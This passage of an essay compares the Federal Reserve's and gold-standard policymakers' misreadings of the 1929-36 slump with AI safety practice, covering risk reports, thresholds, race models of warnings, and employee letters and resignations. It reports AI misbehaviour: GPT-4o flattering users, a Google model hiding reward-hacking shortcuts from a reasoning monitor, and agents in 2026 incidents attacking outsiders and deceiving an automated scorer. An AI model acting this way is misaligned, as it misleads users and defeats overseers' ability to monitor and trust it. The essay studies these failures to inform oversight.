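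These real rates use the price changes that actually happened, which borrowers may not have foreseen. A shopkeeper who expected stable prices would have taken a 2% loan because it looked cheap, but would still have needed the extra 13 sacks to repay it. Ordinary firms also could not borrow at the government's rate. Wheelock notes that yields on riskier company bonds rose during the first three years of the slump, so officials who watched the safest rates missed the tightening for everyone else.

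The Federal Reserve could have worked all this out at the time. It regularly collected the bank data needed to calculate the money supply, and price indexes were available. Its economists had considered these measures in the 1920s and rejected them, partly for sensible reasons. Price indexes could move in different directions, and prices responded slowly, so an index might reveal a problem too late. But these objections mattered much less in 1931, when prices had been falling for two years.

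Officials also watched the price index for signs of speculation and its aftermath. They already believed that a sudden fall in prices meant speculators were dumping goods they had hoarded during the boom, so they took a large fall as evidence that the boom had been excessive rather than as a sign that money might be tight.

### The belief that nothing more would help

*The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History* (Romer and Romer, 2013) argues that the belief that monetary policy is weak did more harm over the Federal Reserve's first century than exaggerated confidence in it did. People naturally come to this belief if money is already as easy as it can usefully be and the economy keeps sinking. In the summer of 1930 the New York Fed proposed buying more bonds, and most of the other regional banks opposed it. One opponent wrote of "the fruitlessness and unwisdom" of pushing down interest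 rates that were already abnormally low. Another called the slump the inevitable result of "an economic debauch", which cheap money could not cure.

Romer and Romer find that opponents of expansion also thought it would do harm. If the Federal Reserve bought bonds and nothing improved, it would lose credibility and be less able to act later. If the purchases did have an effect, they might start another round of speculation. These fears are compatible, since the same policy could be useless now and dangerous later, but together they left almost no time when acting would have seemed right.

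The belief was also hard to disprove, because officials who held it did little and so learned little about what more action would achieve. The large purchases of 1932 should have provided a test. Harrison judged them mainly by whether banks lent out the new reserves, and banks mostly kept them. If banks could not or would not use the credit, he said, "that is another problem". Hetzel, Humphrey and Tavlas (2024), in *Carl Snyder, the Real Bills Doctrine, and the New York Fed*, point out that wholesale prices began to rise in July and production in August, just as Harrison was ending the programme. A few months of improvement do not prove that the purchases worked, and the money supply had only stopped falling, but someone watching prices and production would have had a reason to continue.

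Carl Snyder, the New York Fed's statistician, was the Federal Reserve's most persistent critic of falling prices, but even he partly adopted its measures. He had shown in the 1920s that prices followed the quantity of bank deposits over long periods. In 1923 Strong told him, "Our job is credit," and said prices were not. From 1930 Snyder tracked banks' loans and investments instead of deposits. He still pressed for bond purchases, but he never told his superiors that a collapse in the money supply, which they could have prevented, was causing the slump. Hetzel and colleagues think his change of measure helps explain this omission.

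### Good ratings for a flattering chatbot

In AI, the misleading measure is often user ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in a post that May. During training it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good results. It released the update, which it later called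 the wrong decision.

People tend to like being flattered, at least at first, so flattery can raise a model's ratings even though it is a fault. Doubling the number of trial users would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. Low bank borrowing misled the Federal Reserve in much the same way, because officials associated it with easy money when a deep slump had produced it.

OpenAI's doctrine of release and repair worked fairly well in one respect, because ordinary users found the fault within days and the company fixed it. But OpenAI learned of the fault from public complaints, after the measures it had chosen had missed it. Commercial interest is also a possible explanation, since a model that people enjoy using brings in more revenue. However, a test for flattery would have taken little effort, and OpenAI promised to add one once it understood the problem, which suggests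 an honest error.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco treat such failures as examples of a rule that the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 for monetary policy. When people know how they are judged, they work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to track. With AI, this can happen without anyone intending it, because training changes the model in whatever way raises its score.

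If training has taught a model to produce a good score, the score is less informative, and a second measure helps only if training has not affected it too. The Federal Reserve did not have this problem in 1930, because banks were not trying to make policy look easy, and officials could have seen that it was not by comparing their figures with the price index.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

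This happened in a training accident at Google. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with another model's help, to catch misbehaviour, including shortcuts such as making a program pass its tests without doing what the user asked for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning in one training run, and that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%.

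A model that is penalized for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty by no longer taking them or by no longer mentioning them, and training rewards both equally. After the penalty was introduced, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied entirely on the written reasoning would have missed all of these. The number of shortcuts it caught would still have dropped sharply, so anyone watching only that number would have thought the model was improving.

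Google discovered the problem because it could identify shortcuts without relying on the model to admit to them. It cited the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Other companies face the same risk. In a heading in his discussion of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz says the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

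The result comes from one training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The direction is more likely to, because any penalty on what a model discloses favors disclosing less. A company can reasonably penalize bad actions it detects in other ways, but it has to keep the written reasoning out of the grading if it wants to keep using that reasoning as evidence.

### A low risk that depends on weak models

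Anthropic also publishes reports on the overall risk from its models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 report, the company again judged the risk from misalignment to be low.

METR reviewed that judgement in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was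 weaker than it appeared from outside.

The reason for a low estimate matters because it affects how long the estimate will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 50% chance that monitoring misses it, and a 0.1% chance that the model is capable of succeeding. The overall risk is

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

If a later model has a 10% chance of succeeding and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 0.5%, which is a hundred times higher, even though neither the model's behavior nor the monitoring has become worse. A series of reports that gave only the final figure would look reassuring, with little warning before that changed.

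Anthropic's conclusion may well have been correct, and limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe today. But it would be a mistake to treat a low risk estimate as evidence that alignment is going well. Bank borrowing really was low in 1931, but officials were wrong to take that as evidence that credit was easy.

### What happens outside the list

An AI company's safety framework begins with a list of dangers. For each one, the company works out how the harm could happen, identifies the model capabilities that would make it much more likely, and sets a threshold at that level. It tests new models against the threshold and adds safeguards if a model reaches or approaches it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows this pattern, with separate assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks. The report also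 considers whether a model might notice a test and deliberately do badly, in which case a low score would not show that the model lacks the capability.

Tracking specific dangers works well for those that someone foresaw, but GPT-4o's flattery was not one of them. In April 2025 OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Earlier that month the company had removed persuasion from the list, planning to handle it through other policies. No plausible result in the three remaining categories would have stopped the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

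An incident outside the list has no threshold, so it does not automatically trigger any precautions. Somebody has to classify it, usually under time pressure, and the easiest choice is to call it an ordinary product fault. The team that fixes the fault may then have no reason to look for a wider problem, and nobody is responsible under the framework for noticing when several such faults share a cause.

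Something on the list can also happen in an unexpected way. According to Bowman and colleagues, by October 2025 Anthropic's framework had come into force mainly to deal with people misusing its models. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, the models themselves attacked outsiders during tests, and some of these models had no users yet. A company could have met every requirement for preventing misuse and still had such an incident.

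Thresholds also hide gradual change. A model just below a threshold gets the same formal treatment as one far below it, and several generations can each pass while the margin shrinks. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing how close each model came to the threshold. They still need a separate process for events the thresholds do not cover, including someone with the authority to delay a release while the company investigates.

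### Normalization of deviance

Safety limits can also lose their meaning slowly, as people get used to exceeding them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An organization breaks one of its own safety rules, nothing terrible happens, and it starts to accept the breach, even if nobody is lying or reckless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting this way and compares the drift with three earlier disasters.

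*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but the shuttles had always returned safely, and managers came to regard the damage as tolerable. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay. They had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although the normal rule required proof that it was safe.

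The choice of data also hid the effect of temperature. Engineers and managers compared the temperatures of flights on which the seals had suffered damage, without thinking to include the flights without damage, and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added those flights and found that seals had shown heat damage on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

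The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Because the water level in one tank was high, they also cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor core was losing water. Barkett and colleagues stress that staff had for years handled small faults at the plant with informal fixes, without reporting or analysing them. The operators then faced an unfamiliar combination of faults that their training did not cover.

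Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had gradually given the software more control while letting it depend on a single sensor, and had judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator. A congressional investigation found that managers at the regulator had overruled their own engineers.

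Barkett and colleagues find the same conditions in AI: commercial pressure, confidence based on past success, divisions within companies that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company tends to trust the model and the tests more, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time.

A short run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Challenger* had flown nine times before its last launch. If every flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still have been 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Past successes are even weaker evidence for AI releases, because each new model differs from the last.

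The comparison has a serious weakness, which Barkett and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose three famous disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Many organizations work under commercial pressure, tolerate small faults and never have a catastrophe. Commercial aviation worked under such pressure and tolerated such faults for decades, yet it became extremely safe, largely because independent investigators published what went wrong. A fair test would also compare AI companies with organizations that drifted and recovered. Barkett and colleagues do conclude from aviation that AI needs independent investigators of the same kind.

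### How much proof to require

People who want governments to wait for stronger evidence face a similar problem, because the available evidence depends on what companies and researchers have chosen to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that asking for too much proof can make proof harder to get. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on the cause. A legislator who later asked for evidence about such failures would have found less of it because no law had required Microsoft to explain what happened.

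Casper and colleagues also argue that existing evidence is biased in predictable ways. Researchers study easily measured harms, such as openly offensive answers, more than subtle ones. Harms that have never happened leave no data. AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

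Their opponents include Narayanan and Kapoor, who object that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from very advanced AI. A group led by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues answer that five of the group's seventeen members had undisclosed ties to industry. That is worth knowing, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The history of tobacco shows only that people can demand evidence in bad faith.

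The better reply is to distinguish rules that limit what a company may build or sell from rules that govern how it works, such as a duty to document tests and report incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance is a good reason to adopt documentation and reporting rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Bommasani's group is closer to this position than the two papers' titles suggest. It also wanted incident reporting and testing, though according to Casper and colleagues it gave regulators no particular role in them.

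How much proof to require should also depend on the cost of acting. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of damage and a rule would prevent half of it. The rule is worth adopting if

probability of disaster × 50 > cost of the rule.

A reporting rule that costs 1 unit is justified if the probability is above 2%, while a ban that costs 25 units is justified only if it is above 50%. A single high threshold for both would block the reporting rule until it was nearly too late to learn anything from it. The weak point in this calculation is the cost estimate, because a reporting duty can grow into an expensive bureaucracy and companies usually know more about the expense than regulators do.

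Harrison had set himself a similarly impossible standard. In April 1932 he explained that large bond purchases would have been useless the year before, because banks had lost confidence and would not have lent the money. He wanted signs of confidence before he bought bonds, although the purchases might have restored that confidence.

### The case for fixed measures

Measures and thresholds are still worth keeping, mainly because people choose them before they know the result. Harvey was able to keep finding new explanations for the run on the pound because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would show he was wrong. An AI company that has published a threshold finds it harder to decide, a week before a launch, that a worrying result does not matter.

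Fixed measures also let outsiders check a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section on the risk from AI that automates research in an earlier Anthropic report, and found the section's conclusion inadequately supported. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR could challenge the reasoning because Anthropic had made a definite claim and written down its arguments. If Anthropic had relied on its staff's general impression that things were fine, METR would have had much less to examine.

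The Federal Reserve might have done better with a stricter fixed target. Between 1926 and 1928, Congress held hearings on a bill that would have made stable prices an explicit goal of monetary policy. The Federal Reserve's economists opposed it, and it failed. If it had passed, officials would have been visibly missing their legal target by 1931, and they would have found it harder to call the fall in prices a healthy correction. They might still have argued that the target was beyond their control, as some of them told Congress, but they would have had to say so in public while prices fell.

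Gasser and colleagues prefer a more flexible approach, with a set of measures that each track one aspect of a system, regular independent reviews of whether the measures still work, and expiry dates for tests. Instead of setting a target for user engagement, for example, a company would bring engineers, outside researchers and affected users together to ask who was being harmed. Such a group would have had a better chance of catching GPT-4o's flattery than a company relying on a count of thumbs-up ratings. But if the group can redefine success at every meeting, it can also find ways to justify approving a harmful system, especially if the company chooses its members.

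A company can get much of the benefit of both by keeping each fixed measure and pairing it with another that would expose the most likely misreading. The Federal Reserve needed to look at the change in prices as well as the interest rate. Google needed to count the shortcuts its model took without mentioning them, as well as those it discussed. User ratings could be paired with a test that asks the model to judge the same bad idea twice, once when the user is proud of it and once when the user is doubtful, and records how much the answer changes. The company should choose the second measure before it sees the first result, and keep it out of training.

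## Whose warnings are believed

Policymakers cannot investigate every alarming claim, so they usually judge the speaker first. They ask whether the person is an expert, has been right before, or stands to gain. These are sensible questions, but a doctrine affects the answers. If everyone agrees that the gold standard is the basis of sound finance, the people who run it look like the experts, and anyone who doubts it seems not to understand the subject. Accurate warnings about the Depression circulated for years, some from very famous people, but governments did little in response.

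### Cassel and the scramble for gold

The Swedish economist Gustav Cassel, arguably the best-known economist in the world in the early 1920s, warned in March 1920 that restoring the gold standard could cause a severe depression. Irwin explains that Cassel had concluded from the years 1850 to 1910 that the world's gold had to grow by about 3% a year to keep prices stable. If it grew by only 2%, prices would fall by roughly 1% a year. Cassel expected mines to produce less just as more countries returned to gold and wanted reserves.

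Nobody could do much about the mines, so Cassel wanted central banks to agree to hold less gold. In 1922 he served on a committee of experts for an international conference at Genoa, and the conference adopted a resolution to coordinate the demand for gold. Governments had endorsed his advice, but they never turned the resolution into a binding agreement.

Cassel's influence faded by the middle of the decade. Irwin suggests this was partly because Cassel had repeatedly raised alarms about gold production, which recovered better than he had forecast. Cassel then put more weight on demand for gold. In 1927 he warned of "a general scramble for gold" among central banks. In 1928, the year before American output peaked, he told a committee of the US Congress that tightening credit to stop stock market speculation might depress production and employment.

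The two dangers were very different in size. A shortage that lowered prices by 1% a year would have reduced them by about 4% over four years, but they fell by 42% between 1928 and 1932. Only the scramble had happened, not the slow shortage. But people who had learned to ignore Cassel on mining had little reason to notice that his argument had changed, and his 1928 lectures made the change harder to see because they still blamed "diminished supply" as well as rising demand. He had also said that politicians who promised to restore their old parities were like children, which probably did not help to persuade them.

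In June 1928 the League of Nations decided to appoint a group of experts, the Gold Delegation, to study the problem, and Cassel became a member. At its first meeting, in August 1929, he warned of "grave economic danger ahead" and asked for a quick report. The leading central banks did not want an independent body judging their policies and refused to cooperate. The members also disagreed among themselves, so they delayed by issuing two interim reports, one full of statistics and the other, in Irwin's words, "devoid of substance".

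In January 1932 Cassel and his allies gave the chairman a draft that included a simple calculation. Between January 1929 and June 1931 the world's monetary gold had grown by $917 million. France and the United States had gained $1,767 million, so all other countries together had lost $850 million, more than 15% of what they had held. The majority rejected the draft. Its own report, published in June, blamed economic disruption left over from the war. Cassel answered in a two-page dissent that these difficulties had existed before 1929, when the world economy was growing, so they could not explain why growth suddenly stopped.

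The majority was partly right, since war debts and reparations did make the system fragile. But its explanation didn't include any policy that France or the United States might have to change, and it was published nine months after Britain left the gold standard.

### Keynes and the unions

Keynes had a much better chance than Cassel of changing minds in London. In January 1929 he wrote that recent events were proving Cassel right about gold. But in February 1930 he told the Macmillan Committee, a government inquiry into British finance and industry, that the dangers of leaving gold were such "that I would not even talk about it". According to Irwin, Keynes thought a cheaper pound would increase the burden of Britain's short-term debts in foreign currency, and that leaving would break faith with creditors and damage London's reputation as a financial centre. He recommended public works and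 tariffs instead.

A minister who rejected devaluation in 1930 could therefore say that even the gold standard's most famous critic advised against it. Keynes came to support devaluation only days before Britain suspended the gold standard, and found himself "almost alone" in favouring it openly. His earlier refusal to discuss it may be part of the reason so few others did.

The Trades Union Congress had at least acknowledged the case for devaluation, but MacDonald thought the unions' minds were "rigid". Union leaders had an interest in protecting jobs and benefits, and MacDonald could reasonably take that into account. But the bankers also had an interest in the parity, and he treated their opinion as expertise. If he had discounted both groups' views for self-interest, he would have had to compare their arguments.

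### A second neglect, by historians

Ralph Hawtrey, an economist at the British Treasury, shared many of Cassel's concerns, though he was less direct in predicting a depression. He reasoned that a year's mining adds only 2% or 3% to the world's stock of gold, so over short periods gold's value depends mostly on how much of it people want to hold. Central banks' demand had become the most erratic part of total demand. Between 1920 and June 1924, for example, American monetary gold rose from $2,840 million to $4,488 million, and gold came to buy 70% more goods.

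The economist David Glasner complains in *Friedman and Schwartz, Eichengreen and Temin, Hawtrey and Cassel* that historians have given Hawtrey and Cassel too little credit. Eichengreen wrote in *Golden Fetters* that his explanation of the 1929 downturn "has not previously appeared in the literature". In a footnote, he listed Hawtrey among the closest precedents but faulted him for neglecting the Bank of France. Glasner replies that Hawtrey and Cassel had set out the basic theory well before the slump. He accepts that Eichengreen probably reached it largely on his own and added a great deal of research.

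The complaint seems fair at least for Cassel, who was criticizing the Bank of France's gold purchases in print by 1930. Officials who held to gold standard doctrine ignored him at the time. Irwin thinks later economists also ignored him, partly because Keynes's account of the Depression became the dominant doctrine after the Second World War, and the *General Theory* mostly analysed a single economy without foreign trade.

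### Why a rival may not believe a warning

Competition is another reason to disbelieve warnings. An AI company gains if it warns that the next generation of models is dangerous and its rival slows down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses this problem mathematically.

The model assumes two competing AI labs, each with an early warning system that the other cannot observe. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project, which could make it lose its position in the race, and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning knows the sender might be exaggerating.

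An example with invented numbers shows how an honest warning can fail. Suppose both labs start with a 20% estimate that their next models are dangerous. Lab A's alarm would go off in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. It goes off, and A now puts the danger at

0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%.

A tells lab B. But B thinks that if the alarm had stayed silent, there would still have been a 50% chance that A would claim it had gone off. From B's point of view, A would then report an alarm in 95% of dangerous cases and 55% of safe ones, so the report raises B's estimate only to

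0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.44) = 30%.

Now suppose that a disaster would cost each lab 100 and that a safety project would prevent it. The project costs a lab 40 if both take part and 75 if it acts alone, because it would lose customers to the other lab. A shared project is therefore worthwhile for a lab that puts the risk above 40%, while acting alone is worthwhile only above 75%. Lab A puts the risk at 69%, so it would join a shared project but will not act alone. Lab B puts the risk at 30% and will not join, so neither lab acts, although both would have if B had believed the warning.

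The paper calls its version of this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in one state after the conditions that produced it have changed. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they keep their risk thresholds so high that even compelling warnings do not trigger joint action. A company's published threshold could also be too high if the company chose it with its rivals in mind.

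The paper also finds that a lab makes matters worse by showing only its most alarming evidence, because the rival learns to distrust everything it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. In the example, if B could check well enough to put the chance of a false claim at 5% instead of 50%, A's report would raise B's estimate to 61%, and both would act. The real industry has more than two companies, so the sender would have to convince several suspicious rivals.

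Similar distrust appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software and restricted access to the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

### When the rival believes the warning and speeds up

Better verification solves only part of the problem. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that every warning is true and that everyone can verify it. Even then, a warning can do harm, because a lab that has found a dangerous capability has probably made progress, and a rival may hurry to catch up.

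In Ding's model, a lab with evidence of a hazard can publish it or stay silent. Publishing costs something, but it lets defenders repair the weakness. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which makes an accident more likely. Speeding up is worth more to the rival if the first lab is ahead, and it hurts the first lab more in that case. With the numbers in Ding's example, the rival's gain from speeding up after a warning is

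10 × (chance that the first lab is ahead) − 3 − 3,

where one 3 is the ordinary cost of hurrying and the other is the added cost of hurrying into a confirmed hazard. The rival therefore speeds up if the chance is above 60% and is indifferent at exactly 60%. Among all labs with such evidence, 70% are ahead. The leading labs have most to lose, so they stay silent more often, until the share among those that publish falls to 60%.

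Ding then adds a confidential channel through which a lab can warn defenders without the rival learning of it. The channel reaches fewer defenders, but the results improve a great deal:

| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading labs that report a hazard they have found | 18% | 31% |
| Other labs that report one | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |
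| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | −0.159 |

Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. The more useful result is that a leading company's silence is weak evidence that it has found nothing. Payments for reporting can also backfire. In the same example, a much larger payment produces more warnings but makes the rival certain to speed up, and the overall risk of an accident rises.

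Complete openness might work differently. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), if every lab publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Even the labs that are winning would have to publish.

### The employees' letter

Employees have less to gain than their companies from slowing a rival, so outsiders might trust their warnings more. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They said society may need "the option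 to buy time", in a passage quoted by the software developer Manton Reece.

Senior people signed it too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, according to counts reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Anthropic's higher share fits its founding doctrine, though signing may also have been easier at a company whose chief executive had signed.

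Some people still hesitated to be named. A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Many of them may simply have wanted to avoid publicity.

The request was for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, and it did not require any employer to slow down now. Such a mild request was easy for executives to sign, much as the Genoa resolution had been easy for governments to accept in 1922. An earlier letter in 2026 had asked more of employers. In it, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of their AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic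 had refused.

### The resignations

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for three years, announced he was leaving because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (quoted in Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

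Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss as marketing than a company's would have been. He told Axios that he left two months before his stock options vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but it does not make the warning correct. Readers also could not check what he had seen inside the company.

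Jacob Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In an internal chat seen by *The New York Times*, one employee wrote that staff had all been saying the same thing and that only the publicity was new. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarizes that report and adds that staff at several companies had privately urged executives to pause.

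This gap between private and public opinion narrowed within days after one person spoke publicly. AI researchers had less reason to keep quiet than a British minister in 1931, whose public doubts about the gold standard could have started a run on the pound.

David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years there and had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. He mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's doctrine of releasing systems and then fixing their problems. He wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that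 it continued to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Miles Brundage, a former colleague who had been OpenAI's head of policy research, had made a related criticism in March 2025. He argued that a new company post on safety inclined OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Robinson could also cite a concrete case, the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Brundage, like Cassel before 1929, could only argue about what might happen.

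On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In a talk in Copenhagen earlier in the year (CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*), he said that AI companies race even when well-meaning people lead them, because those that fall behind will disappear. He saw common rules for every company as the only way out.

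### Leaving or staying

The letter is more likely than Coxon to have had a concrete effect. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated problems, partly in response to the concerns behind the letter. Coxon had announced his departure only the day before, so he is unlikely to have caused those steps. But the letter does not deserve all the credit, because it appeared during the summer's incidents, which gave the companies strong reasons of their own to pause and investigate.

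Staff who stayed also produced evidence that no outsider could have. For example, Anthropic's researchers ran the experiments that overturned the company's July account of its cybersecurity incidents. If every researcher who worried about safety had left in August, that account might still stand. This is the strongest argument against Bengio's advice, but it depends on managers letting staff investigate and publish, which outsiders cannot assume happens at every company.

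Leaving did more to inform the public. Coxon brought an internal argument to a very large audience and prompted a senior colleague to agree publicly, which the cautiously worded letter had not done. The chief executives called for a slowdown the same month, though they were under several pressures at once. Robinson's essay has so far produced little beyond a general assurance from OpenAI.

Critics of the gold standard did equally badly whether they worked inside official institutions or outside them. Hawtrey worked for the Treasury, and Cassel sat on the Gold Delegation while attacking central banks in the press. Neither had any power over the people he was trying to persuade. An employee at an AI company who is deciding whether to resign should probably ask how much influence they have there. Staying makes sense for someone who can run a test, delay a release or put an objection on record.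 Someone whose managers listen to objections and then ignore them loses much less by leaving, and will be more convincing afterwards if outside investigators can confirm the claims.

### Which critics the AI safety community hears

The AI safety community has its own explanation for why people ignore its warnings. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise any alarm about AI, and does so too early. People rightly dismiss the warning, then dismiss it again when the danger becomes real because everyone already believes it is foolish. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient.

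Cassel's loss of influence fits this pattern well, but the pattern does not hold for every alarm. Some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o's flattery before its release, and they were right the first time. The idea is also convenient for people who give warnings, because they can treat any dismissal as a sign that they are merely early.

The community does listen to some critics. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes the methods behind claims that models already scheme, such as one paper's statement that several leading models "readily engage" in it. It was probably better received because its authors share the community's basic concern. A report from AISI called for more rigorous methods "precisely because we think these risks should be taken seriously" (quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). The same article describes how researchers from AISI, Oxford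 and elsewhere reviewed 445 AI tests and found that papers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence supports.

Critics who start from different concerns seem to have less influence. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, and the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in 2024 that many people working on extinction risk do not really focus on those issues. Bengio, who has worked on both, told him the choice between them is a false one. Safety engineers are another example. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for abandoning risk thresholds engineers established during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Its examples include an article that Amodei co-wrote.

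Some of this selection is reasonable, because a critic who has never studied advanced models may misunderstand them, and nobody has time to answer everyone. A critic's industry ties are also a reason to discount their views. But people in the AI safety community depend on funding and on the importance of their subject, so the same discount should apply to them.

Ignoring safety engineers looks especially unwise after the incidents of summer 2026. Many of the human errors were ordinary, such as failing to check that a test was really offline, and engineers in older industries have long experience with errors like these. Those engineers would have been less help with the models' behaviour, such as the agents' attempts to deceive an automated scorer. Specialists in misalignment had worried about such behaviour for years.

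Nobody has measured how much the community judges a criticism by its source. A fairly simple experiment could do so. Researchers could collect criticisms from safety researchers, ethicists, engineers and company staff, then ask one group of community members to rate the arguments without names and a second group to rate them with names attached. If the engineers' arguments scored well only when anonymous, the community would be discounting arguments because of who made them, as MacDonald did with the unions.

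## What changed policymakers' minds between 1931 and 1936

Warnings from Cassel, the unions and eventually Keynes do not seem to have persuaded any major government to give up gold. Yet five years after Britain suspended, almost no country was still on it. Surprisingly few of the exits fit the explanation that policymakers watched prices and jobs collapse and rightly concluded that they should leave. Britain's leaders still believed in gold when they left it, and France's stayed on it for five years after Britain had shown that a country could survive leaving.

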